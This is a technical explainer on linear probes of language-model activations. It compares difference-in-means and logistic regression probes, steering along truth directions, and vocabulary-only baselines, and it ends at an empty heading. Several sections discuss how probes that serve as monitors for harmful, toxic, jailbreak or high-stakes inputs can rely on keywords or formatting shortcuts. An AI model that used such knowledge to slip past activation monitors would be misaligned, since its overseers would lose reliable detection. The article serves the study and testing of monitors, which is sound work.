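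A difference-in-means probe overfits real activations less than isotropic noise because the variance of real activations is concentrated in fewer directions. The formula for random labels should therefore replace d with an effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components (the uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them). Li and Subramani report that in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 240 of the 4,096 components account for half of the variance and 2,051 for 90%, so the effective dimension is at most about 860. With 200 examples per class, random labels would then produce a separation of at most about 2.9 on the training data, which still corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98.

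### What ends up in the averages

Optimising a linear probe can shift its direction away from the line between the two class averages to cancel noise in the activations. A difference-in-means probe controls for this effect because its direction always follows that line. The direction is still inaccurate when the averages are noisy.

A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark discuss in an appendix, gives another reason to single out θ. If all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores the activation, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. Removing the component along θ makes the two class averages equal, so it removes everything a linear probe could use. In the two-coordinate example, this leaves only x₂, and a probe trained on it has an AUROC of 0.5. Removing the component along the corrected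 direction leaves the averages different, so a new probe could still reach 0.75.

But θ contains everything that differs between the averages, related to harm or not. Suppose activations are sums of vectors for separate features, and "kill" occurs in 60% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. Then θ includes half of the vector for "kill". If this vector is four times as long as the one for harm, and harm is present in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, the word contributes twice as much to θ as harm does. The plain probe can't reduce the word's weight, even though harm predicts the label better. So it doesn't protect against keywords, and on some datasets it may be more vulnerable to them than logistic regression.

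The word "kill" contributes nothing to the difference in means if it is equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark similarly train on statements together with their negations. A model might represent how closely Paris and France are associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The association should largely cancel when the class means include both kinds of statement.

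If researchers can't balance a feature, they can measure its direction and subtract it. Li and Kim did this to check whether their probes were detecting how acceptable a sentence sounds rather than whether it is grammatical. They computed difference vectors φ for properties such as plausibility and factual truth, and removed the component of θ along φ:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ/|φ|²) φ

They subtracted the average of all these vectors and, separately, the single vector most similar to θ. The probes worked about as well as before in both cases. To check that the method could remove a signal, they also subtracted the average of 26 difference vectors from other grammaticality datasets, and the probes could then no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These results make it unlikely that the probes relied mainly on the properties tested, but the method can't rule out a feature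 for which nobody has built a dataset.

### A few very large coordinates

The plain probe also depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while a second coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the label. With 200 examples per class, the class means on the second coordinate typically differ by about 10 by chance. The estimated θ then points about 79 degrees away from the first coordinate, and the AUROC on new data falls to about 0.50, compared with 0.92 for the first coordinate alone. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation shrinks the chance difference to 0.1 and restores an AUROC of 0.92.

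Language models do have such coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values up to 100,000 times larger than others, always in the same few coordinates. LLaMA2-7B had two such coordinates, and the huge values occurred only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues count a model as having massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

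Sun and colleagues also found that these values hardly depend on the input. A value that is the same in every prompt cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. It may not cancel when only some of the activations contain it, for example because a probe averages over the last eight tokens and the first full stop is among them in only some prompts. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that the huge values appear when a single coordinate in the input to a particular layer is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model).

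The problem varies between models. Li and Subramani found that a single principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Large coordinates can also distort comparisons between directions. Tsatsos measured the cosine between the difference-in-means directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a model trained from it. Without rescaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model, the cosine averaged 0.82 and hardly varied. Rescaling works well here because the huge values are in individual coordinates. If a direction with very high variance were spread over many coordinates, dividing each by its own standard deviation would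 leave much of the distortion, and removing it would require a correction that includes the correlations between coordinates.

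## What comparisons with difference-in-means probes have found

Marks and Tegmark compared difference-in-means probes with logistic regression probes for classifying statements as true or false. They tested each probe on kinds of statements it hadn't been trained on, and shifted a model's activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model's answers changed.

### True and false statements

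Marks and Tegmark's main datasets contain short statements built from templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). A third template gives English translations of Spanish words. Other datasets insert "not" into the statements about cities and translations, replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they picked each country as often as it appears in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

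They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To choose where to probe, they took a false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true one (with "Toronto" instead), and checked whether the model became more inclined to call the statement true. Activations at the last word and the closing punctuation were among those that had this effect, which suggests that the model stores something about the whole statement there. They therefore probed activations at the punctuation mark, using layer 15 in the 13B model.

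The comparison included contrast-consistent search (CCS) as well as difference-in-means and logistic regression. CCS needs no labels, only pairs of statements with opposite truth values, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart.

On datasets not used for training, difference-in-means was less accurate on average than the other two methods in the 7B model and about as accurate in the larger ones. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the 13B and 70B models, all three kinds of probe were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations after training only on comparisons of numbers. Memorised words don't easily explain this result, since the two datasets have hardly any words in common.

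### Changing the model's answers

For the second comparison, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They added the probe's direction to the activations at the new statement's last word and punctuation mark if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true.

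They report the result as a normalised indirect effect. For false statements, this is

effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

where each D is an average over many statements. Suppose D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the push raises it to 0.37 for the false ones. The effect is then 0.77 / 1.0 = 0.77. An effect of 0 means that the push did nothing, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones.

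The table gives the effect of turning false into true, then the effect of turning true into false. All the statements are Spanish translations, which none of the probes were trained on.

| Training data | Probe | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
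| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference-in-means | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference-in-means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
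| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, difference-in-means directions had much larger effects than logistic regression directions. In the 70B model, the gap was mostly small, and logistic regression was better at turning true into false on both sets of city data. Because two models of the same family differed this much, the 13B result may not hold in other models.

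The 13B results also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on the model. The logistic regression probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of translations correctly, but pushing along its direction had effects of only 0.07 and 0.13.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scale each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement raises the probe's score to that of the average true statement. For difference-in-means, the scaled vector is δ, the full difference between the two averages. For a probe whose direction is at an angle α to δ, it has length |δ| cos α. A logistic regression probe at 60 degrees to δ therefore gives a vector half as long as δ, and one at 80 degrees gives a vector only 17% as long. Adding vectors of equal length along both directions would show how much of the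 gap is due to the direction itself.

The size of the push could also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. In the 13B model, adding the "smaller than" dataset to the "larger than" dataset made the probes more accurate on translations, but cut the effects of difference-in-means from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Their plots show that in this model, the two datasets separate true from false in opposite directions. The difference in means of the combined data is the average of the two datasets' differences, which would largely cancel and leave a short vector. In the 70B model, the two datasets separate in a common direction, and adding the second one hardly changed the effect. This fits the explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

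### A direction from likely text

The last two rows of the table come from a control. Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages, each ending with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages aren't factual statements, so a probe that separates the two kinds of ending detects likelihood, or something correlated with it, rather than truth.

Probes trained on likelihood instead of truth were good at telling true Spanish translations from false ones, because the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a translation has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where this correlation is negative. It is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations, since "France" is still the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The probes trained on truth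 must therefore use something besides likelihood.

The interventions are harder to interpret. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on judgements of truth. These were larger than the effects of every logistic regression direction trained on actual truth. They were also larger than those of the difference-in-means direction from both kinds of number comparison, though only by 0.01 in turning true into false.

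Marks and Tegmark suspect that the correlation of 0.95 is responsible, but leave the question open. The model's judgment of whether "carne" means "meat" might depend on how probable it had rated the word "meat". Shifting its activations to make a word seem more probable would then also make the statement seem true. The direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of endings. In either case, the effect shows that the model's answers depend on something represented along this direction, which may not be truth.

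The same doubt applies to the directions trained on truth, because every intervention used ordinary translations, where the true statements and the likely ones are nearly the same. Negated translations would be a better test. If the model takes the "not" into account, making the last word seem more expected should no longer make a false statement seem true, but pushing along a truth direction still should.

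In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained difference-in-means probes on the likely text in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the truth datasets. One version used activations, and the other used what they call centroids, the gradient of the sum of a component's outputs with respect to its inputs. The centroid probes transferred better, which Walker and colleagues take as confirmation that centroids capture the model's act of producing a truthful statement. But a probe that detected only likelihood ought to fail on negated statements. If a probe trained on likelihood does well on truth, either it has picked up something else or likelihood predicts truth in the test data, and better transfer alone can't distinguish these explanations.

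### The worst-case argument

Nora Belrose, who worked on the erasure theorem in the previous section, has argued that editing activations along the difference in means is optimal in the worst case. Her argument is a reason to expect these edits to have large effects even when logistic regression classifies just as well.

Suppose that a later part of the network reads a concept from the activation x as a linear score w·x + b. We don't know w or b. We assume only that the score is of some use, meaning that it predicts the label with a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess. The argument then has three steps:

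1. Every useful score is higher on average for positive examples than for negative ones, so w·δ > 0. Cross-entropy is convex, so replacing each example's score with its class average can't increase the loss. If the positive class didn't have the higher average, a single constant would do at least as well.
2. Adding δ to an activation therefore raises every useful score.
3. No other direction can guarantee this. For any vector v that points in a different direction from δ, take w = δ/|δ| − v/|v|. Then w·δ is positive, so a small multiple of w with a suitable offset gives a useful score. But w·v is negative, so adding v lowers that score.

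The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. If w is almost perpendicular to δ, adding δ will hardly move the score. Someone who knew w could change the score more by adding a vector of the same length along w. Logistic regression in effect guesses w by assuming that the network reads the concept in the way that best predicts the label. This guess can be badly wrong, because the network may read the concept in a less predictive way.

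The argument also assumes that the readout is linear, that the class averages are exact, and that the labels match the concept the network reads. The second assumption fails when the averages are noisy, and the likely text calls the third into question. On that text, δ is guaranteed to raise every useful linear score for likelihood, but there is no such guarantee for truth. The argument also doesn't show which probe classifies better.

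### Later comparisons

A more recent comparison favours trained probes for classification. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements from eight datasets, including fact-checks, film plots and legal questions. They recorded the activation just before each answer and labelled it by whether the answer was true. They trained four kinds of probe on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

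Adarsh and colleagues found that logistic regression and linear support vector machines (linear classifiers that keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples) were the most accurate probes. Difference-in-means probes reached what they call "reasonable accuracy", and nonlinear MLP probes were less accurate than the top two. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, and cancelling correlated noise helps most in that setting. They describe their difference-in-means probe without the covariance correction, which may partly explain why it was less accurate than the top two.

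Adarsh and colleagues also steered the models along the difference-in-means directions. In three models, this switched nearly all test answers between true and false in almost every dataset. In Qwen3-4B, the share of answers switched ranged from 11% to 100%. These figures are for the layer and strength that switched the most answers. Without the same test on logistic regression directions, they don't show that difference-in-means steers better.

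Li and Kim's grammar study also has no logistic regression probe for comparison, but they gave difference-in-means probes a demanding transfer test. They trained the probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each targeting a particular kind of grammatical error. By their criterion for success, the probes worked on 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

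Li and Kim say that their accuracies are generally lower than those Wang, Qiu and colleagues got with logistic regression. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the two studies used different sentences and Li and Kim always used the last layer instead of looking for the best one.

They also tested whether the probes relied on likelihood, more directly than the likely-text control does. They trained probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and grammatical sentences from the least probable 20%, which reverses the usual relation between grammaticality and likelihood. Likelihood then enters the difference in means with the wrong sign, so a probe that relied on it should do badly on ordinary sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

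The directions were still partly specific to the training data. Probes trained on one kind of error, using the activation at the end of the sentence, were on average 6.6 points more accurate on that kind than on others. The difference was 14.0 points when using the activation at the word where the error becomes apparent.

### What a gap between the probes means

If logistic regression beats difference-in-means on held-out prompts from the same source, it may have learned a useful correction for correlated noise. If the noise is correlated because the network represents two features in overlapping directions, both the correlation and the advantage may well persist in new data.

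But logistic regression may also have fitted a shortcut. Suppose that harm shifts the first coordinate by 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The harmful prompts also come from a website that omits the final full stop, which shifts the second coordinate by only 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in means is (2, 0.5), so it mostly follows harm. Given enough data, logistic regression divides each shift by the variance and gets (2, 50), so it mostly follows the missing full stop. These are the AUROCs if the noise is normally distributed and uncorrelated:

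| Test data | Difference-in-means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Full stops unrelated to harm | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Full stops missing only from harmless prompts | 0.91 | 0.00 |

On data from the original source, reliance on a spurious cue looks the same as a useful correction. Telling them apart requires testing both probes, without retraining, on new data in which the suspected cue no longer correlates with the label.

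An AUROC below 0.5 is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in the trained probe's score. A drop is inconclusive because a useful correction can also fail when the correlations in the noise change. If the difference between the class averages, δ, stays the same, a change in normally distributed noise can't invert the corrected probe's ranking, because δ·Σ⁻¹δ is always positive. For the ranking to invert, something that distinguished the classes in training must have become associated with the opposite class.

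The absence of a gap doesn't rule out a shortcut, since both probes may rely on the same keyword.

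## Vocabulary-only baselines

Researchers train a second classifier on the same labels, using only the words of the input, to find out whether a probe could have got its score from keywords. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network has computed anything beyond those words.

### Partial-input baselines

The idea comes from research on natural language inference. Given a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field", a model must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. Their guidelines gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting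 on a couch" (contradiction).

In natural language inference, the label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so nobody should be able to tell it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It got 67.0% of the SNLI labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, it got 52–54% right, compared with about 35%.

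The crowd workers tended to contradict a premise by writing "nobody" or "never", or by claiming that someone was sleeping. For entailments, they tended to replace "dog" with "animal". They often added a reason or purpose to neutral hypotheses, which made them longer, so half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have relied on many small cues.

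*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the label without the premise when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses from different models share some patterns. This matters for probes because researchers often use language models to write training prompts.

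A vocabulary-only baseline applies the same idea to probes. A hypothesis shouldn't predict its label at all, so a hypothesis-only score clearly above chance reveals a flaw in the dataset. The words of a prompt, however, are legitimate evidence of whether it is harmful, so a high vocabulary-only score may just mean that the task is easy. The probe has to beat that score before we can conclude that the network represents more than which words the prompt contains.

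### Building the baseline

The simplest baseline lists all the words in the training prompts and turns each prompt into a vector of word counts, called a bag of words. "How can I kill a Python process?" gets a 1 for each of its seven words and a 0 for thousands of others. A linear classifier then needs one weight per word.

Naive Bayes computes these weights directly from the training data. Suppose "kill" occurs in 30 of 100 harmful prompts and 1 of 100 harmless ones. With add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary prompt with the word and one without it to each class, the shares are 31/102 and 2/102. The weight is the logarithm of their ratio:

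weight of "kill" = ln(31/2) = 2.74

If the classes are equally large and we ignore the other words, a prompt with "kill" is therefore 15.5 times as likely to be harmful as harmless. Without smoothing, a word that occurred in one harmful prompt and no harmless ones would get an infinite weight. One version of naive Bayes also counts absent words. The absence of "kill" then gets a weight of only ln(71/100) = −0.34, because most harmful prompts don't contain the word either.

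By itself, "kill" is a poor detector despite its large weight. Its AUROC is only 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.01)/2 = 0.645, because 70% of harmful prompts don't contain it. But if there are ten such words and they occur independently, about 97% of harmful prompts contain at least one, compared with 10% of harmless ones. Checking for any of the ten gives an AUROC of 0.94.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. If "pipe" and "bomb" always occur together and each has a weight of 2.74, the classifier adds both weights and gives odds of 240 to 1, although the second word adds no information. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can divide the weight between the two words. The two methods differ in much the same way as difference-in-means and logistic regression probes.

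Several changes to the features can make the baseline stronger:

- **TF-IDF** multiplies each count by a factor such as ln(N/n), where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. If "how" occurs in 180 of the 200 prompts, its factor is 0.11, compared with 1.86 for "kill". Software usually also scales each vector to length one, so long prompts don't get larger scores just for having more words.
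- **Word pairs** restore a little of the word order. "Not bad" becomes a feature with its own weight, separate from "not" and "bad".
- **Character sequences**, typically three to five characters long, allow "kill", "killer" and "killing" to share features. They also help with misspellings and, if the researcher keeps punctuation and capitals, with formatting cues such as a missing full stop.

Text length needs a separate baseline because scaling TF-IDF vectors removes most of the information about length. If a classifier that uses only length has an AUROC of 0.85, a probe with an AUROC of 0.86 may be detecting little besides length.

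### Matching the probe's conditions

The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same text as the network. For example, an activation in the middle of a model's response also reflects the prompt, so the baseline needs the prompt and the response up to that point.

The baseline should also use the same training and test prompts as the probe. If the probe is tested on new templates while the baseline's training and test sets share templates, the baseline can exploit repeated phrases that were unavailable to the probe. The vocabulary and the TF-IDF factors should come from the training prompts alone.

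Whether a probe beats a vocabulary-only baseline can depend on how many labels each is trained on. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained classifiers to detect toxic messages. With 500 labels, a linear probe on Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, had an AUROC of 0.896, and TF-IDF with logistic regression had 0.836. Toxic messages were rare, so the 500 labels included only about 38 of them, too few to cover much of the relevant vocabulary. With all of the roughly 5,080 training labels, TF-IDF rose to 0.904. Comparing that score with the probe's 500-label score would make words look as good as activations, even though the probe led by 0.06 when both had 500 labels.

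A probe chosen from 30 layers and several designs will probably beat a vocabulary-only baseline with default settings, even if the probe uses only the words in the prompt. Researchers can use cross-validation on the training prompts to choose the baseline's features and penalty strength, as well as the probe's layer.

### Probes on the input embeddings

TF-IDF has to learn every word from labelled examples. If "rifle" never occurs in the training prompts, it gets no weight, however many harmful prompts mention guns. A language model has already learned that the two words are related, and its input vectors, also called input embeddings, reflect this. A linear probe on their average is also a vocabulary-only baseline, because

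w·(e₁ + … + e_T)/T + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_T)/T + b

where e₁ to e_T are the embeddings of the prompt's T tokens. Each token contributes a fixed amount w·e, wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it. But the probe can't choose these amounts freely. It has only as many weights as the model's width, a few thousand, for a vocabulary that is usually much larger. Tokens with similar embeddings therefore get similar weights, even if some of them never occurred in training.

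The probe has to average over the whole prompt for this to work. If it uses only the last token, and every prompt ends in the same marker, its input is identical for all prompts and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if the words distinguish the classes. Some older models, such as GPT-2, add a vector for each position to the embeddings, so the average also carries some information about the prompt's length.

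Comparing all three classifiers helps to locate the source of a probe's advantage. If the embedding probe beats TF-IDF, the model's knowledge of related words is useful. If a probe on a later layer beats the embedding probe, the layers in between have added something, such as information about context. (Subtracting the scores can understate this, which is the problem that conditional probing addresses.)

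Activations in later layers still depend heavily on wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token at every layer of several models. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again in later layers. This might suggest that the middle layers depend least on wording.

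But a second test by Rizwan and colleagues suggests the opposite. They compared the activations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that used mostly the same words but meant something different. The sentence and its paraphrase should be the closest pair. Failures were most frequent at about the depth where tokens were hardest to identify, and on the harder of the two datasets they remained common in the upper layers. The test measured overall distances, so a linear probe may still find a direction in which shared words matter little. Even so, choosing a middle layer doesn't prevent a probe from relying on keywords.

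### Toxicity, jailbreaks and sentiment

Lee and Kondor used TF-IDF to check linear probes that they had transferred from one model to another. They trained the probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, then ran the same unlabelled texts through this model and a second one. They fitted a linear map between the parts of the two models' activations that the probes use, so they could use the probes on the second model without training new ones.

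The baseline used logistic regression on up to 10,000 words and word pairs. The table gives AUROCs for four properties. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and moderation means detecting content that a moderator would flag.

| Property | TF-IDF | Original probe | Transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B | Transferred to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
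| Jailbreaks | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

On jailbreaks, the vocabulary-only baseline matched the original probe and beat both transferred probes. On sentiment, all the probes beat the baseline by a wide margin. The toxicity results fell between these two. On moderation, only the original probe beat the baseline, by less than two points.

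The original probes needed labels, and texts labelled for Qwen-2.5-7B can also be used to train a word classifier or a new probe on Mistral. The comparison with 500 labels each is therefore fairer than Lee and Kondor's contrast between the transferred probes, which they describe as needing no labels, and TF-IDF, which needed thousands. For sentiment, new probes on the two target models reached 0.958 and 0.975, compared with 0.710 for TF-IDF, so the activations' advantage there doesn't come from having more labels.

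Lee and Kondor attribute this advantage to sentiment depending on how words combine, as in sarcasm or "not bad". However, their baseline included word pairs, so it could represent "not bad". Part of the gap may instead come from the many words people use to praise and complain. TF-IDF has to learn each of these words from the labels, while the language models had already learned that words like "dreary" and "tedious" are similar. TF-IDF was still improving quickly as labels were added, from 0.54 with 25 labels to 0.71 with 500 and about 0.84 with all of them. A probe on the input embeddings would show how much of the gap comes from knowing which words are similar.

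They also removed every test example that contained any of the 50 single words most predictive for TF-IDF. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.951 to 0.969. On sentiment, TF-IDF fell from 0.845 to 0.702 and the probe only from 0.966 to 0.944. The probes therefore don't depend on those 50 words. But the test is harder on TF-IDF by design, because it removes that baseline's best cues. A probe that relied on a different or longer list of words could also have kept its score.

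For jailbreaks, the filter left no positive examples, so every jailbreak contained at least one of the 50 words. Lee and Kondor infer that the words are nearly equivalent to the class, but that doesn't follow, because ordinary prompts may contain them too. If jailbreaks tend to be long, they will also contain more words from almost any list.

Another test used balanced classes, with positive and negative examples chosen to have similar vocabularies. TF-IDF still scored 0.706 on toxicity, compared with 0.852 for the transferred probe, and it remained ahead on jailbreaks, with 0.828 against 0.778. The paper says this design removes lexical shortcuts entirely, but TF-IDF should then have scored about 0.5.

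### High-stakes conversations

A baseline that does well on familiar data can fail when the vocabulary changes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The main one was an attention probe, which gives each token a linear score and averages the scores with learned weights.

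On new examples written by GPT-4o, this probe had an AUROC above 0.99. On six other datasets, which included chats, medical reports and social media posts, it averaged 0.916. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a support vector machine with TF-IDF features on the same GPT-4o examples as the probe, after finding that this combination worked better than plain word counts or logistic regression. They chart its results on the six datasets without giving the scores, and call it "significantly worse" than the probe.

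The training data put the word classifier at a disadvantage. McKenzie and colleagues had removed examples with words such as "minor" and "trivial" that made the label too easy to predict. About 39% of the examples were in Hindi, German or French. These hardly help a word classifier on English text, but a language model may represent a word and its translation similarly. The six datasets also differed from the training data in vocabulary, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence between word frequencies of 0.82 to 2.50, compared with 0.02 for new GPT-4o examples.

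These conditions are realistic for a monitor, which has to work on conversations unlike those in its training data, and the result is good evidence that the probe is more useful there than a list of words. However, a bag-of-words classifier had an accuracy of 88.9% on the training data, so the result doesn't show that the words in that data were weak predictors of the label. It isn't clear whether this accuracy was measured before or after the filtering. Comparing the two classifiers on new GPT-4o examples as well would separate the effect of new vocabulary from the probe's advantage on familiar text.

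A probe that beats the baseline can still rely on keywords. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' handwritten tests, someone had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### When words do as well as the probe

If a TF-IDF classifier and a probe both have an AUROC of 0.98, the words are enough to predict the label on that test set, but the probe may have used something else that predicts it equally well. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how AI judges explain failures, makes the same distinction for partial-input baselines, whose success shows that a cue is available but not that a model relies on it.

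Gururangan and colleagues concluded that full models, which read both the premise and the hypothesis, rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. This arguably goes further than their results support. They divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models was 93.4% accurate on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This drop is consistent with their conclusion, but a model that merely reproduced the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would have scored 0% on the hard examples. The full model must therefore have used a good deal of other information, most likely from the premise.

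If a probe and a word classifier are equally accurate, comparing their mistakes can help show whether they rely on similar cues. Suppose each misclassifies 4 of 100 prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share 0.16 mistakes on average. If they share three or four, they probably do rely on similar cues, unless those prompts are mislabeled or difficult for any classifier. When mistakes are this rare, the comparison needs a large test set.

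A tie at a low score can instead mean that the task is too hard for the full model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced inference examples that people had written to fool existing models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. In the second round, the language model RoBERTa got 43.3% right with the premise and hypothesis and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The same training gave RoBERTa about 86% on MultiNLI, so the training data don't explain the low scores. The examples were too hard for the full model to gain much from reading the premise. Similarly, if a probe and its baseline both score 0.6, the network may represent the property in a way that a linear probe can't read.

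### When the probe does better

If the probe beats the baseline under equal conditions, it has used something that the baseline couldn't. This need not be the meaning of the prompt. It could be:

- **Topic.** A probe can recognise "grenade" as a weapon even if the training prompts mention only guns and knives. It will beat TF-IDF, but it may also flag "How did the grenade get its name?"
- **Format.** Many word classifiers discard capitals, punctuation and line breaks. If the harmful prompts come from a website with its own layout, a probe can use the layout.
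- **Word order.** One set of prompts may put the request first and the other may put it last, even though both use the same words.

Stronger baselines can test some of these explanations. A probe on the input embeddings can detect topic from related words, a classifier on character sequences can detect format, and a classifier on longer word sequences can use more of the word order. But a baseline that reads the entire text in order, such as a fine-tuned language model, may have learned to recognise harm, so if it matches the probe, that is not evidence that the probe relies on a shortcut.

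A word classifier also misses some shortcuts completely. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by adding one of three code words to each premise in SNLI and one of three to each hypothesis. Each label is assigned three of the nine possible pairs, so that every code word occurs equally often with every label. A single code word therefore doesn't reveal the label, but a model that uses both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

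The same can happen within a prompt. Suppose harmful prompts contain either both "hello" and "thanks" or neither, while harmless prompts contain exactly one of the two. If the two patterns in each class are equally common, each word occurs in half of the prompts in each class. Neither word then helps a linear classifier on word counts or a linear probe on the averaged input embeddings. But if a later layer has computed whether the two words occur together, a linear probe there can combine this with the presence of each word to predict the label perfectly, without any information about harm.

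## Tests in which the words no longer give away the label

When a probe and a word classifier perform equally well, the result doesn't show what the probe relies on. Researchers can test this by changing the prompts. They can write harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words, replace the harmful content of a prompt but keep the sentence around it, or delete the most predictive words.

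These designs test for different things. The table shows what three hypothetical probes would do. One detects alarming words, one detects the sentence frame (the wording around the harmful content, such as "How to make a ..."), and one detects harm.

| Test prompts | Word detector | Frame detector | Harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words: "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" | can't separate them | can't separate them | separates them |
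| Content replaced: "make a bomb" becomes "make a bread" | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| Word deleted: "How can I a person?" | harmless | harmful | harmless |

Only the same-words design distinguishes the harm detector from both of the other detectors. A word detector passes the replacement test because the alarming word is gone. Deleting the harmful verb doesn't distinguish a word detector from a harm detector either, because the prompt then no longer asks for anything harmful.

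### Probes trained on ordinary datasets

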